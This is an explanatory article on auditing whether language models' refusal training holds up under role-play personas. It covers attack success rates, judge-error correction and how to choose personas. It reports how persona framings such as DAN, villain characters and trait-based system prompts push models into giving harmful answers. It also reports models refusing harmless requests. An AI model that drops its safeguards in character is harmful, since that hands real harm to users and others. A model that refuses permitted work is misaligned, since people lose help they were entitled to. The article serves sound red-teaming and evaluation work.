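# Choosing personas to audit whether a model's safety training resists role-play and persona framing

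## What a persona audit tests and why its personas decide the result

A persona audit tests whether a language model still refuses harmful requests when it plays a character, such as a careless person, a film villain, or a warm and tidy colleague. The auditor assigns the character, makes requests the model should refuse, and counts how often it complies. Two honest auditors can test the same model with the same requests and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different characters.

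### Refusal training and personas

A language model's first round of training teaches it to continue text, harmful or not. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, and this second round includes refusal training. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects harmful prompts, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the model until it produces such refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred.

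Pang and colleagues consider both forms weak against attacks unlike those in the training data. This is probably a large part of why personas work, since a model may have been trained on a request many times as a plain question but never as a question to a pirate. Fine-tuning on refusals also tends to change mainly the opening words of an answer, so a model that gets past its usual "I cannot" may go on to comply. Adding more refusal examples makes the model refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word.

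A persona is any character, role or set of traits that someone tells or leads the model to adopt. It usually appears in the system prompt, the text a deployer places before the conversation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, count even the standard line "You are a helpful assistant" as a persona. Persona framing is a broader term for anything that makes the model answer as a persona, such as a system instruction, a game or a story.

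A single prompt may assign the model a character, put that character in a story and add an order never to refuse. If the model fails, any of these could be the cause. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) varies persona, scenario and added instruction separately while keeping the request the same, and finds that their effects depend on the context.

### How the audit runs

The auditor draws up a list of harmful requests and a list of personas, then puts every request to the model under every persona. It helps to picture a grid with one row per persona and one column per request. Each cell holds one answer, and a judge (a person, or more often another model) labels it safe or unsafe. The attack success rate, or ASR, of a persona is the share of its row that the judge labels unsafe:

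ASR(persona) = unsafe answers under that persona ÷ harmful requests put to it

One extra row holds the same requests without a persona. Subtracting its ASR from a persona's ASR gives the persona gap, which measures how much the persona changes the ASR. The simplest way to summarize the whole audit in one number is to average the rows, though an auditor may prefer another measure, such as the worst row.

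The audit tests every persona on the same requests with the same judge. This is the design's strength, because a difference between two personas' results can't come from one having drawn easier requests. But the final average describes only the personas the auditor included, and the grid provides no basis for choosing them.

### The first attacks, and what has changed since

Users discovered that personas could get around a model's safeguards before researchers measured the effect. Early in 2023, a prompt began to spread on Reddit that told ChatGPT to play "DAN", short for "do anything now", a character free of its maker's rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts (texts that people write to get past a model's safeguards) and traced the first of the DAN family to 8 January 2023. That spring, in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari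 and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 90 personas and scored the toxicity of its remarks from 0 to 1. The average was 0.11 with no persona, 0.06 for "a good person" and 0.62 for "a bad person". In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) tested 43 categories of misuse and raised GPT-4's rate of harmful completions from 0.23% to 42.48%. For each request, they had a model propose five personas likely to comply with it, so the 42.48% doesn't estimate the effect of personas in general. It is probably too low even for these matched personas, because the automatic judge missed about a third of the harmful answers.

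These numbers come from old models, and OpenAI acted against the famous prompts. The original DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, and Shen and colleagues found that after a ChatGPT update that November, about 71% of the prompts they tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, which suggests that the defence depended more on the wording than on the role-play. An audit that reuses well-known persona texts likewise risks measuring whether the developer has seen them.

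Later work also found that personas can strengthen a model's refusals as well as weaken them. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a public set of test attacks, from 53.2% to 70.9%. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that, at the start of a conversation, models with an assigned persona followed more harmful requests than models without one, and also refused more harmless ones. Pang and colleagues train a safe character into the model as a defence. On the attacking side, Zhang and colleagues replaced the hand-written persona with an automatic search. An auditor in 2026 therefore can't assume the direction or size of a persona's effect.

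### A good refusal rate that does not survive a persona

The ordinary refusal rate can't replace testing with personas, because a model that refuses firmly without a persona may still comply when given one, as recent models from the French developer Mistral do.

A small independent test in 2026 took 30 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of 313 forbidden requests, and used the benchmark's own automatic grader to score the answers for harm from 0 to 1. Mistral-Small-2603 and Mistral-Medium-3.5, released in March and May, refused 28 or 29 of the 30 bare requests (93–97%) and had harm scores of 0.03–0.04. The tester then put the same requests inside a fixed wrapper in the user's message, which asked the model to answer as a named character. The tester changed only the name and did not optimise the wording. The harm scores of every Mistral model in the test rose to between 0.45 and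 0.51.

Five models from other developers, run as a comparison, averaged about 0.04 under the same wrapper. Their worst result was 0.17, for Qwen3-8B playing cartoon villains, and no other went above 0.10. The wrapper therefore exposed a weakness in Mistral's models that the bare test missed, rather than one that all models share. Ministral-8B, from December 2025, refused only 77% of the bare requests, so a buyer who compared it with the 2026 models on bare requests alone would have seen a real improvement without learning that the persona problem was as large as before.

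Villain personas led to the most harm, morally grey characters to less, and heroes to the least. But even Gandalf and Hermione Granger could raise harm above the level seen without a persona, so an auditor who tests only nice characters may still find some harm, but not its full extent.

Thirty requests is a small sample, and one failure in thirty is compatible with a true rate well above 10%. The harm score also can't be used as an attack success rate, because it measures how bad an answer is. But neither limitation explains much of the jump from 0.04 to nearly 0.5.

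One of the five comparison models was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. It appears to resist personas when judged by its scores under named characters, but it looks quite different under another kind of persona.

### Twenty-four personas on one model

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds its personas from personality traits. It starts with psychology's standard set, the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Ten personas set one trait high or low and leave the other four moderate. Ten more combine traits into types such as "Conscientious Cooperator" or "Volatile Aggressor". The last four represent the three Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) and a composite of them. Each persona is a system prompt of about 50 words.

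The last item on the list is a neutral baseline, a mild system prompt that describes a helpful assistant with moderate traits. A persona gap measured against it therefore compares two descriptions, rather than a description and an empty prompt.

The researchers gave the model about 380 harmful requests under each persona. The requests come from published benchmarks and cover eight domains: medical, financial and legal, cybersecurity, misinformation, violence, privacy, bias, and manipulation. Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. Three people also labelled 100 answers and agreed with one another fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), but this doesn't directly show that Llama Guard 3's labels match theirs. In a separate check on 1,500 answers, Llama Guard 3 matched the majority of three automatic judges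 90.5% of the time, but it was one of the three. The labels are good enough to tell 4% from 40%, but less reliable for differences of a percentage point or two.

On Llama-3.1-8B the system-prompt results, from highest to lowest, were these:

| ID | Persona | ASR | ID | Persona | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P04 | Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | P08 | Low agreeableness | 11.3% |
| P17 | Anxious Impulsive | 39.2% | P02 | Low openness | 10.8% |
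| P22 | Narcissism | 35.0% | P01 | High openness | 10.5% |
| P24 | Dark Triad composite | 31.3% | P19 | Quiet Idealist | 8.7% |
| P09 | High neuroticism | 31.3% | P10 | Low neuroticism | 5.9% |
| P23 | Psychopathy | 27.6% | P14 | Stoic Conformist | 5.8% |
| P21 | Machiavellianism | 23.5% | P05 | High extraversion | 5.6% |
| P18 | Calm Manipulator | 21.3% | P03 | High conscientiousness | 5.4% |
| P06 | Low extraversion | 20.9% | P20 | Competitive Achiever | 4.0% |
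| P11 | Reckless Antagonist | 19.7% | P12 | Conscientious Cooperator | 3.7% |
| P13 | Chaotic Risk-Taker | 18.4% | P25 | Neutral baseline | 3.3% |
| P15 | Volatile Aggressor | 16.6% | P07 | High agreeableness | 2.7% |
| P16 | Calm Authority | 14.7% | | | |

At baseline, the model gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of the 380 requests, or about a dozen. With the low-conscientiousness persona, it gave unsafe answers to 41.4%, or more than 150. The 24 personas average 17.3%, and one of them, high agreeableness, is slightly below the baseline. Li and colleagues also tested other models, and personas delivered by altering a model's internal activations, and got different results.

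Some of the order is predictable, but an auditor who picked the "dangerous" personas by their names would get several wrong. The plain introvert (P06) does worse than the Volatile Aggressor, and high neuroticism ties with the Dark Triad composite. The Reckless Antagonist combines low conscientiousness with low agreeableness, but its rate is less than half that of low conscientiousness alone. The Calm Authority differs from the Conscientious Cooperator only in its low neuroticism, a trait that looks harmless on its own at 5.9%, yet its rate is four times the Cooperator's.

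Wording also matters, apart from the traits. Machiavellianism and narcissism have identical trait profiles in this design and differ only in how the prompt presents them, yet their results are 23.5% and 35.0%, respectively.

### A pass and a fail from the same table

Suppose a developer and an auditor agree that the model passes if its average ASR over five personas stays below 10%, a threshold chosen here only for illustration.

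Two auditors test the same model with the same requests and the same judge, but each picks five different personas. The first picks high conscientiousness (P03), high extraversion (P05), high agreeableness (P07), the Conscientious Cooperator (P12) and the Competitive Achiever (P20). The average is 4.3%, and the model passes comfortably. The second picks low conscientiousness (P04), high neuroticism (P09), the Anxious Impulsive (P17), narcissism (P22) and the Dark Triad composite (P24). The average is 35.6%, and the model fails by a wide margin.

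No five personas in the table average lower than the first set or higher than the second, and an auditor would need the finished table or some luck to find either set. Still, there is a reasonable argument for each. Businesses configure assistants to be diligent, friendly and cooperative, so the first auditor can claim to have tested the model as customers will meet it. The second can reply that a safety audit exists to find trouble, and that testing polite personas reveals little. The scores in the table can't settle this disagreement because it is about what the audit is for.

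A smaller disagreement can also flip the verdict. An auditor who wants to be systematic might test the high end of each Big Five trait (P01, P03, P05, P07 and P09). The average is 11.1%, a narrow fail. But many psychologists name the fifth trait, neuroticism, by its opposite end, emotional stability. That naming choice makes P10 the high end instead of P09 and lowers the average to 6.0%, so the model passes.

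Random variation between runs does not explain the spread between personas. Li and colleagues repeated every condition three times, and the variance between personas was 82.5 times the variance between runs. That ratio is a little inflated because they ran the model at temperature zero, which removes almost all randomness from its answers, so the reruns were nearly identical. A fairer comparison is between personas and request domains. Averaged over all 25 rows, the ASR ranges from 6.8% in the bias domain to 25.2% in misinformation, while across personas it ranges from 2.7% to 41.4%. On this model, the choice of personas affects the result more than the choice of domain does.

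Testing all 24 personas and reporting the average, 17.3%, keeps an auditor from picking five convenient ones, but the average still depends on what is on the list. Li and colleagues wrote the list for their own purposes. They used extreme versions of each trait to make effects easy to see, and they gave the Dark Triad four of the 24 places. The average is 14.9% without those four and 29.4% for those four alone, so if the threshold were 15% instead of 10%, including the Dark Triad would decide the result. The list also has no named fictional characters, the kind of persona that defeated the safety training of Mistral's models.

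An auditor can limit a finding to the personas tested. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which reran classic psychology experiments on language models, found that giving the model a persona sharply reduced its refusals, and attributed the effect to "either tested persona, not personas in general". The first auditor can likewise say that Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.3% under five named personas on these requests. To claim that its safety training resists role-play, the auditor would need a reason to think those five represent the rest, and the other 19 rows of the table are evidence that they don't.

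## Deciding what counts as failure and what the audit will claim

The auditor who passed Llama-3.1-8B and the one who failed it disagreed about what a persona audit is for. They need to settle that before testing by writing down which answers count as failures and what the audit will claim. The rule for labelling failures determines what the attack success rate measures, and the claim determines how the auditor uses the rows of the grid, such as by averaging them or taking the worst one.

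### What the judge should label unsafe

A persona changes how a model talks as well as what it reveals, so the judge has to grade answers that requests without a persona rarely produce. A model playing a pirate may refuse in pirate dialect. One playing a film villain may gloat for a paragraph about poisoning the city without naming a poison, and one playing an anxious character may object, hesitate and then supply half the steps. The auditor needs a rule for whether each of these counts as a failure.

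The clearest failure is harmful content, meaning an answer that gives the user something they could use to cause harm, such as working attack code or a finished piece of disinformation. The answer's tone is irrelevant because it doesn't change how usable the content is.

In-character bluster is threatening language that contains nothing a person could use to do harm. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the claim the audit is meant to support. If the audit tests whether the model helps people do harm, bluster counts as safe. A toy maker who wants to know whether a talking bear will threaten children should count it as a failure, though a toxicity score would measure it better than an attack success rate (ASR) does.

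Automatic judges can label an answer unsafe even when it gives no usable help with a harmful request. When Li and colleagues applied the Dark Triad composite by altering Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations, some answers were incoherent, and Llama Guard 3 often labelled them unsafe because they contained fragments of harmful content. One such answer, to a request for attack code, contained no code. The researchers saw this mainly when they altered the activations strongly, so such errors probably inflate the figures in the system-prompt table very little.

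Partial help is harder to classify. Under the system prompt for low conscientiousness, the same model answered a question about undetected plagiarism by wondering why anyone would want to do that, then offering general tips about changing a few words. The answer was labeled "unsafe", which is defensible, but one could also argue that the tips were worthless. If a third of this persona's unsafe answers were that vague, a rule requiring usable detail would cut its ASR from 41.4% to 27.6%, and it might no longer be the worst persona in the table. Because careless personas give less careful help, the rule for partial help can change how the personas rank as well as the average ASR.

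A practical solution is to have the judge sort answers into refusal, bluster, partial help and full help, and to report the ASR twice, once counting partial help as safe and once counting it as unsafe. If the verdict is the same both times, the audit doesn't need to settle whether partial help is a failure.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model could pass any test made only of harmful requests by refusing every request while in character. The auditor therefore also needs to test harmless requests under the same personas.

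Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured how often models refuse such requests. They asked 16 open models to do three harmless tasks, which were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating a text's politeness, and rating its offensiveness. Each prompt asked how a person matching one of 15 descriptions, such as "a Black person" or "an able-bodied person", would label the text. This is a more limited use of a persona than having the model play a character throughout. Testing every combination was impractical, so the researchers paired each text with ten random combinations of persona and prompt wording, which gave 30,000 to 50,000 prompts per task.

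False refusals averaged 1.37% on the logic task, 5.64% on politeness and 14.68% on offensiveness. Two old Llama 2 models account for most of the offensiveness average. They refused 76.54% and 87.36% of those prompts, while the other fourteen models averaged about 5%. Llama-3.1-8B refused 6.12%. Personas mattered in some models. Gemma2-9B, for example, refused almost nothing without a persona but 13.18% of prompts with one. Across models and tasks, the persona "a Black person" drew refusals 14.67% of the time, compared with 4.24% for "an able-bodied person". But model and task each explained more of the variation than persona did. An auditor who checks for false refusals with arithmetic questions will find hardly any, so the harmless requests should touch the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones.

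This study's method of counting refusals wouldn't suit a role-play audit. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues classed an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and didn't have people check the results. This would miss a refusal worded the way a pirate would say it. Their list also includes "no", which could begin an ordinary answer to a question like "Would a Muslim person classify this as...?"

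Lowering the ASR can also increase false refusals. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, trained two models to ignore personas when deciding whether to refuse. The average refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 5.4% to 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.8% to 17.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. An auditor should report this rate beside the ASR and never subtract one from the other, because the result would be zero for a model that wrongly refuses a tenth of harmless requests and wrongly answers a tenth of harmful ones, hiding both faults.

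### How the judge's mistakes distort the numbers

Even with a clear rule, the judge will misapply it sometimes. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it labels safe. Assume, for illustration, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are unsafe, the judge catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 safe ones. It reports 135 failures, or 13.5%, when the true rate is 10%. In general:

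observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating prevalence from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend using it for AI judges and estimating both error rates from a sample of answers that people have also labelled.

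With the assumed values, the correction lowers the running example's mean ASR from 17.3% to 14.5% but raises the worst persona's from 41.4% to 42.8%. It lowers the ASR when the true rate is below one in three, because the judge's false alarms then outnumber the failures it misses, and raises it when the true rate is above that.

High agreeableness has an observed ASR of 2.7%, which the formula turns into an impossible −2.7%. This happens because a judge with a specificity of 0.95 would flag 5% of answers even if the model never failed. Llama Guard 3's specificity on these answers is therefore probably higher than the assumed value, at about 0.97 or more. But if a judge's specificity really were 0.95, an auditor could not use it to tell a 2% failure rate from zero. Three of the 24 personas and the neutral baseline fall below that 5% false-positive rate, and so does the 4.3% average of the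 auditor who passed the model.

In practice, too, the correction matters most when rates are low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to an AI judge that decides whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so the correction leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

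A judge that misses most failures causes a worse problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge of customer-transaction agents found about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge reports a failure rate of zero, an auditor can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. The correction formula doesn't solve this either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small. With a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.95, the denominator is 0.15, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly seven points in the corrected rate.

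Comparisons between personas seem safer, because the false-alarm term cancels when the auditor subtracts one rate from another. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the denominator, so the running example's observed gap of 14.0 points becomes 16.5 after correction. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes under every persona. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing one set of error rates across models relies on a similar assumption.

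The assumption is doubtful for personas, because only some of them produce bluster. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.97 on plain refusals but 0.85 on a villain's theatrical ones. A model that never gives harmful help would be marked harmful 3% of the time without a persona and 15% of the time as the villain, and the 12-point gap would come entirely from judging errors. The remedy is to have people label answers from the villains and the baseline separately, and to correct each group with its own error rates.

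The running example doesn't include those error rates. The kappa of 0.71 measures only how well the people who labelled the 100 answers agreed with one another. The automatic judges agreed with each other about as well, with a kappa of 0.665 for all three together and pairwise values from 0.607 (Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma) to 0.715 (Llama Guard 3 and GPT-Safeguard). But judges can agree on a wrong label, and none of these figures separates missed failures from false alarms.

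The 100 human-labelled answers could help to do that. Li and colleagues balanced them by delivery method and by Llama Guard 3's label, so only about 50 come from system prompts, and Llama Guard 3 labelled half of all 100 "unsafe", a far higher share than in the system-prompt audit. Anyone who estimates sensitivity from these answers first has to reweight them to match the audit's share of "unsafe" labels.

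When failures are rare, most human labels are best used on safe answers, because uncertainty about specificity then matters most. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, an audit with a true failure rate of 14.5% and the error rates assumed above should collect roughly four truly safe answers for each truly unsafe one. They suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten of each, to learn which error rate needs more labels.

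### Six claims from the same grid

Once the labels are in place, the auditor can summarize the grid in several ways, each suited to a different practical question. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposed two of these summaries, union coverage and the Variant Sensitivity Measure, for jailbreak attacks with adjustable settings. In that paper, "best" means best for the attacker, so the "best" configuration in a persona audit is the model's worst persona.

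| Claim | Formula | Running example | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR | Sum of each persona's weight × its ASR | 17.3% with equal weights | Estimating failures when the mix of personas in use is known |
| Worst ASR | Highest ASR of any tested persona | 41.4% | Deciding whether customers may choose any persona on a list |
| Share above a bar | Personas with an ASR above the bar ÷ personas tested | 16 of 24 above 10% | Judging how much of a catalogue of characters needs repair |
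| Persona gap | Mean ASR with personas − ASR without one | 14.0 points | Deciding whether to fix role-play or refusal in general |
| Union coverage | Requests answered unsafely under at least one persona ÷ all requests | Needs request-level data | Finding what a user who can switch personas could obtain |
| Variant Sensitivity Measure | (Best for the attacker − mean) ÷ best for the attacker | 0.58 | Checking whether the worst result is typical |

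The mean across personas is the natural choice for a company that knows how its customers configure the model, but it has little meaning without that knowledge. Weighting the personas equally assumes that users meet the psychopath as often as the cooperative colleague, so the auditor has to state the weights.

The highest attack success rate (ASR) for any persona doesn't depend on how personas are weighted, but it's still an average over requests. The low-conscientiousness persona has an ASR of 41.4% overall, 60.0% on cybersecurity requests and 26.0% on bias requests. A buyer who cares about malware should ask for the cybersecurity figure.

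The share of personas above a threshold is easy to explain, but small changes in the threshold can alter it. Three personas have an ASR between 10% and 12%, so raising the threshold from 10% to 12% cuts the count from 16 to 13. The judge's errors can also affect the count. With the sensitivity and specificity assumed earlier, a true rate of 10% produces a measured rate of 13.5%, and only 13 personas exceed that.

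The persona gap helps distinguish a model that personas make unsafe from one that was already unsafe without them. If a model answers 60% of harmful requests unsafely without a persona and 62% with one, the gap is only two points, and the main problem is the unsafe baseline. The audit therefore needs to report the baseline alongside the gap. An average gap can also hide opposite effects from different personas. In the running example, the individual gaps range from −0.6 points for high agreeableness to 38.1 for low conscientiousness.

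The Variant Sensitivity Measure is zero when all personas have the same ASR, and approaches one when a single persona accounts for nearly all the failures. At 0.58, the running example's mean is 58% below its worst rate, so quoting 41.4% as typical would be badly wrong. But the measure doesn't measure how safe the model is. A model with a worst ASR of 1% and a mean of 0.42% also gets 0.58, while a model that fails 90% of the time under every persona gets zero. The measure is useful as a note beside the worst ASR, but should never be used as a pass mark.

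Adding personas also affects these summaries differently. Suppose the developer adds 24 more characters that behave like the high-agreeableness persona. The mean falls from 17.3% to 10.0%, the share above 10% falls from two thirds to one third, and the Variant Sensitivity Measure rises to 0.76, although the model hasn't changed. The worst ASR stays at 41.4%. Adding personas can never lower the worst ASR or the union coverage, but a developer can keep both low by leaving out unpleasant characters.

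### When personas fail on different requests

To calculate union coverage, the auditor needs the individual cells of the grid. This invented example has three personas and six requests:

| Persona | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless person | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe | safe | safe | 33% |
| Film villain | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe | safe | 33% |
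| Warm colleague | safe | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | safe | 17% |
| At least one persona | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe | 67% |

The worst persona gets unsafe answers to a third of the requests, but a user who tries all three gets them for two thirds. If the model had failed on R1 and R2 with both the villain and the careless person, and on R1 with the colleague, every ASR in the right-hand column would be the same, but the union would be only 33%. Row averages can't distinguish these cases. For the running example, the published averages show only that union coverage is between 41.4% and 100%.

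Maple and colleagues measured the difference on 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They used PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites a request after each refusal and tries again. PAIR has three templates for instructing the attacking model to argue through role-play, through logical appeal, or by citing an authority. They ran each template for one, two and three rounds, which makes nine configurations, and used HarmBench's own classifier as the judge.

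On Mistral-7B, the authority template with three rounds had the highest success rate, at 69%. Logical appeal reached 55% and role-play 53%. Together the three templates succeeded on 88% of the requests. The mean over all nine configurations was 39.7%, and the Variant Sensitivity Measure was 0.425. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the best configuration reached 75% and the combined rate was 93%.

A defender who looked only at the 69% would therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker can get. Maple and colleagues want the result for the best single configuration published with the union, because an attacker need not stick to one configuration. They consider the objection that the best single result is the right one to report because it shows what an attacker can do, and accept that it's a valid measure of the strongest configuration. Their recommendation seems right, and it applies directly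 to a chat service where users can switch characters at will.

It's less clear that the templates reach different requests because of their content. If the three templates had succeeded independently of one another at their one-round rates (19%, 17% and 24%), together they would have covered about 49% of requests. They covered 48%. After three rounds, independence would give about 93%, and the observed figure was 88%. PAIR's rewriting involves chance, so three runs of the same template might also have covered many more requests than one run, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. Also, only one of the three templates is a persona framing. The study is good evidence that a single ASR understates total exposure, but weak evidence about how much of the difference a set of personas would add.

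An auditor can fill that gap with little extra work by running the neutral baseline as many times as there are personas and taking the union of those runs. The difference between the personas' union and the baseline's measures the personas' effect better than their union alone. In the running example, where reruns were nearly identical, the baseline's union would stay close to 3.3%.

### The ideal of a refusal that ignores the persona

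All six summaries describe how a model behaves under a list of personas. None sets out how it ought to behave. Li, Wen and colleagues propose a standard, which they call the structural separation hypothesis:

P(safe answer | persona, request) ≈ P(safe answer | request), for every persona and every harmful request

If a request is harmful, the model should be about as likely to answer safely with any persona as with none. This standard applies only to whether answers to harmful requests are safe, so a model playing a pirate may keep the accent and refuse as rudely as the role demands.

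The researchers' hypothesis that a model's attack success rate (ASR) is approximately equal with and without a persona is really a target, and auditing against it requires two additions. The first is a low ASR without a persona, because a model that complies with every request also satisfies the formula. The second is a numerical limit on the difference between the two rates, such as five percentage points.

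The formula also applies to each request separately. A persona could make the model refuse ten requests it answered at baseline and answer ten it refused, and its gap would be zero. High agreeableness is only 0.6 points below the baseline, but that average doesn't show whether the failures fall on the same requests. An auditor who wants to claim invariance should report how many requests changed label in each direction.

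"For every persona" makes this a claim about the worst case, which a mean can't support. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, offer a suitable measure, although they designed it for accuracy on ordinary tasks. They take a group of personas that shouldn't affect performance, subtract the no-persona score from each persona's score, and report the lowest result:

robustness = smallest value of (score with persona − score without persona)

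If the score is the share of harmful requests that the model answers safely, the running example's robustness is −38.1 points, which comes from the low-conscientiousness persona, and the ideal is zero. The lowest of many noisy differences tends to be negative even when personas have no effect, so the auditor has to compare the result with what chance alone would produce.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues applied the measure to nine open models on 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Their irrelevant personas specified only a name, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or a favourite colour. Depending on the model and the kind of persona, these details significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, and the worst drops were close to 30 percentage points. Larger models weren't reliably more robust. These results make it hard to assume that a model will ignore an irrelevant persona, although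 the tasks didn't measure refusal.

### Roles that may change the right answer

One objection to invariance is that some roles should change what the model answers. A poison-control assistant for hospital staff should discuss lethal doses that a homework helper shouldn't, and a tool for a company's own security testers should explain attacks. An auditor who counts every such answer as a failure will penalize the model for correct behavior.

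*Principled Personas* measures robustness only for attributes that are irrelevant to the task. For relevant ones, such as education or expertise, Luz de Araujo and colleagues want the model's performance to follow the persona. The same distinction can be applied to refusal, where a role is relevant if it changes how much harm the answer is likely to do. "You are careless and disorganized" describes the model's character and gives no information about who is asking or why, unlike "Hospital pharmacists use this service", which isn't really a persona.

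The auditor can test the objection in a particular case by running the same requests three times: with no system prompt, with the facts about the deployment alone, and with those facts plus the character. Suppose that, by the ordinary labelling rule, a hospital assistant answers 8% of the requests unsafely with no system prompt, 20% with the statement about pharmacists, and 21% when it also plays a brilliant toxicologist. The deployment facts added twelve points and the character added one. Whether the twelve points are acceptable is a question about hospital policy. If the figures were instead 8%, 9% and 21%, the deployment facts would explain almost none of the increase and the objection would fail.

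Anyone who can write the system prompt can claim to run a hospital, which weakens the test. The stated context justifies an answer only if someone has checked it, such as when the developer verifies which customers get the medical version. Where users write their own system prompts, the auditor should treat that context as part of the attack.

Legitimate roles can also call for more caution. A tutor for small children should refuse things that a general assistant answers, so a negative persona gap there is good behaviour, and requiring strict equality would wrongly penalize it. A one-sided requirement is therefore more sensible for most audits. A persona shouldn't make an unsafe answer more likely by more than a stated tolerance, unless the auditor has listed its role as an exception.

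That list has to be written before the results are known, because afterwards a developer can excuse almost any persona's failure by finding a respectable occupation for it. The 24 personas in the running example need no exceptions because they are combinations of personality traits, and making the assistant careless or narcissistic doesn't give the user a better reason to receive working malware.

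## Assembling the pool of personas

An auditor whose claim extends beyond personality traits needs a different list from the 24 personas of Li and colleagues. The auditor should decide what that list must represent before choosing any personas for it.

### Describing the population first

Pollsters distinguish the population they want to describe from the list they sample. A telephone poll is meant to describe voters, but it samples phone numbers, so it misses voters without a phone. In a persona audit, the population is every persona the claim covers, and the pool is the list or generator the auditor draws personas from.

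A usable description of the population states who can set a persona, where it enters the conversation and what limits apply. For a children's story app, it might be "every character on the app's menu on 1 March, in the app's own wording". That population is small enough to test in full. A company that sells access to its model might write "any character description of up to 500 words, in English, that our usage policy lets a customer put in the system prompt", and there is no list of all the descriptions that fit. If the concern is hostile users of a public chat service, the population is any text that gets the model to answer as someone else, whether or not a policy allows it.

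An auditor who doesn't check that the description is precise enough ends up with a population of whatever was easy to find. To check it, the auditor can give two colleagues the description and twenty borderline texts, such as "You are a helpful assistant", a historical dictator persona, or a request for a villain's speech in a screenplay, and have them separately sort which texts belong. If the colleagues often disagree, the description needs another clause.

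### Where personas come from

| Source | What it covers well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment logs and operators' system prompts | Personas in actual use, and how often people use them | Products not yet launched, rare attacks, characters that filters already block |
| Public jailbreak collections | Texts that attackers have shared | Private attacks and ordinary characters |
| Grids of personality traits | Every combination of the chosen traits, including dull ones | Jobs, backstories, goals, famous characters |
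| Inventories of roles | A wide range of jobs, archetypes and creatures | How often anyone uses them |
| Large synthetic collections | Many varieties of ordinary people | Often villains and rule-breakers |
| Domain experts and affected groups | Realistic details that outsiders don't know | Anything the few authors didn't think of |

Auditors can learn how common a persona is only from logs, which outside auditors rarely get to read, for good privacy reasons. If the developer offers "a representative selection" instead, it is choosing the personas used to test its own model. It is better for the auditor to write the selection rule, such as every system prompt in use on a given day that describes a character, and for the developer to apply it and remove personal details.

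Public jailbreak collections show how effective personas can be when they are designed to get harmful answers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 1,100 combinations of persona and question from the collection that Shah and colleagues built in 2023. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the personas, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Shah and colleagues had matched their personas to the requests, so these rates are weak evidence of how an ordinary character would perform, but they show that the 2023 prompts still worked on the three models.

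A trait grid leaves out personas defined by a job or a fictional character, such as a hospital pharmacist or Gandalf, even when every combination of traits is tested. Five traits at three levels (low, moderate, high) make 243 combinations, and the 24 personas in the running example cover at most 23 of the 242 that aren't neutral. Testing all 243 on 380 requests would take 92,340 answers, which is feasible with an automatic judge.

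The best-known synthetic collection is Persona Hub, which Chan and colleagues presented in 2024 as a set of a billion personas for generating varied training data. They didn't build it for safety testing, and its size is a poor guide to its coverage. For example, a dozen villains cover the characters offered in a villain-themed game better than a billion descriptions of plausible people.

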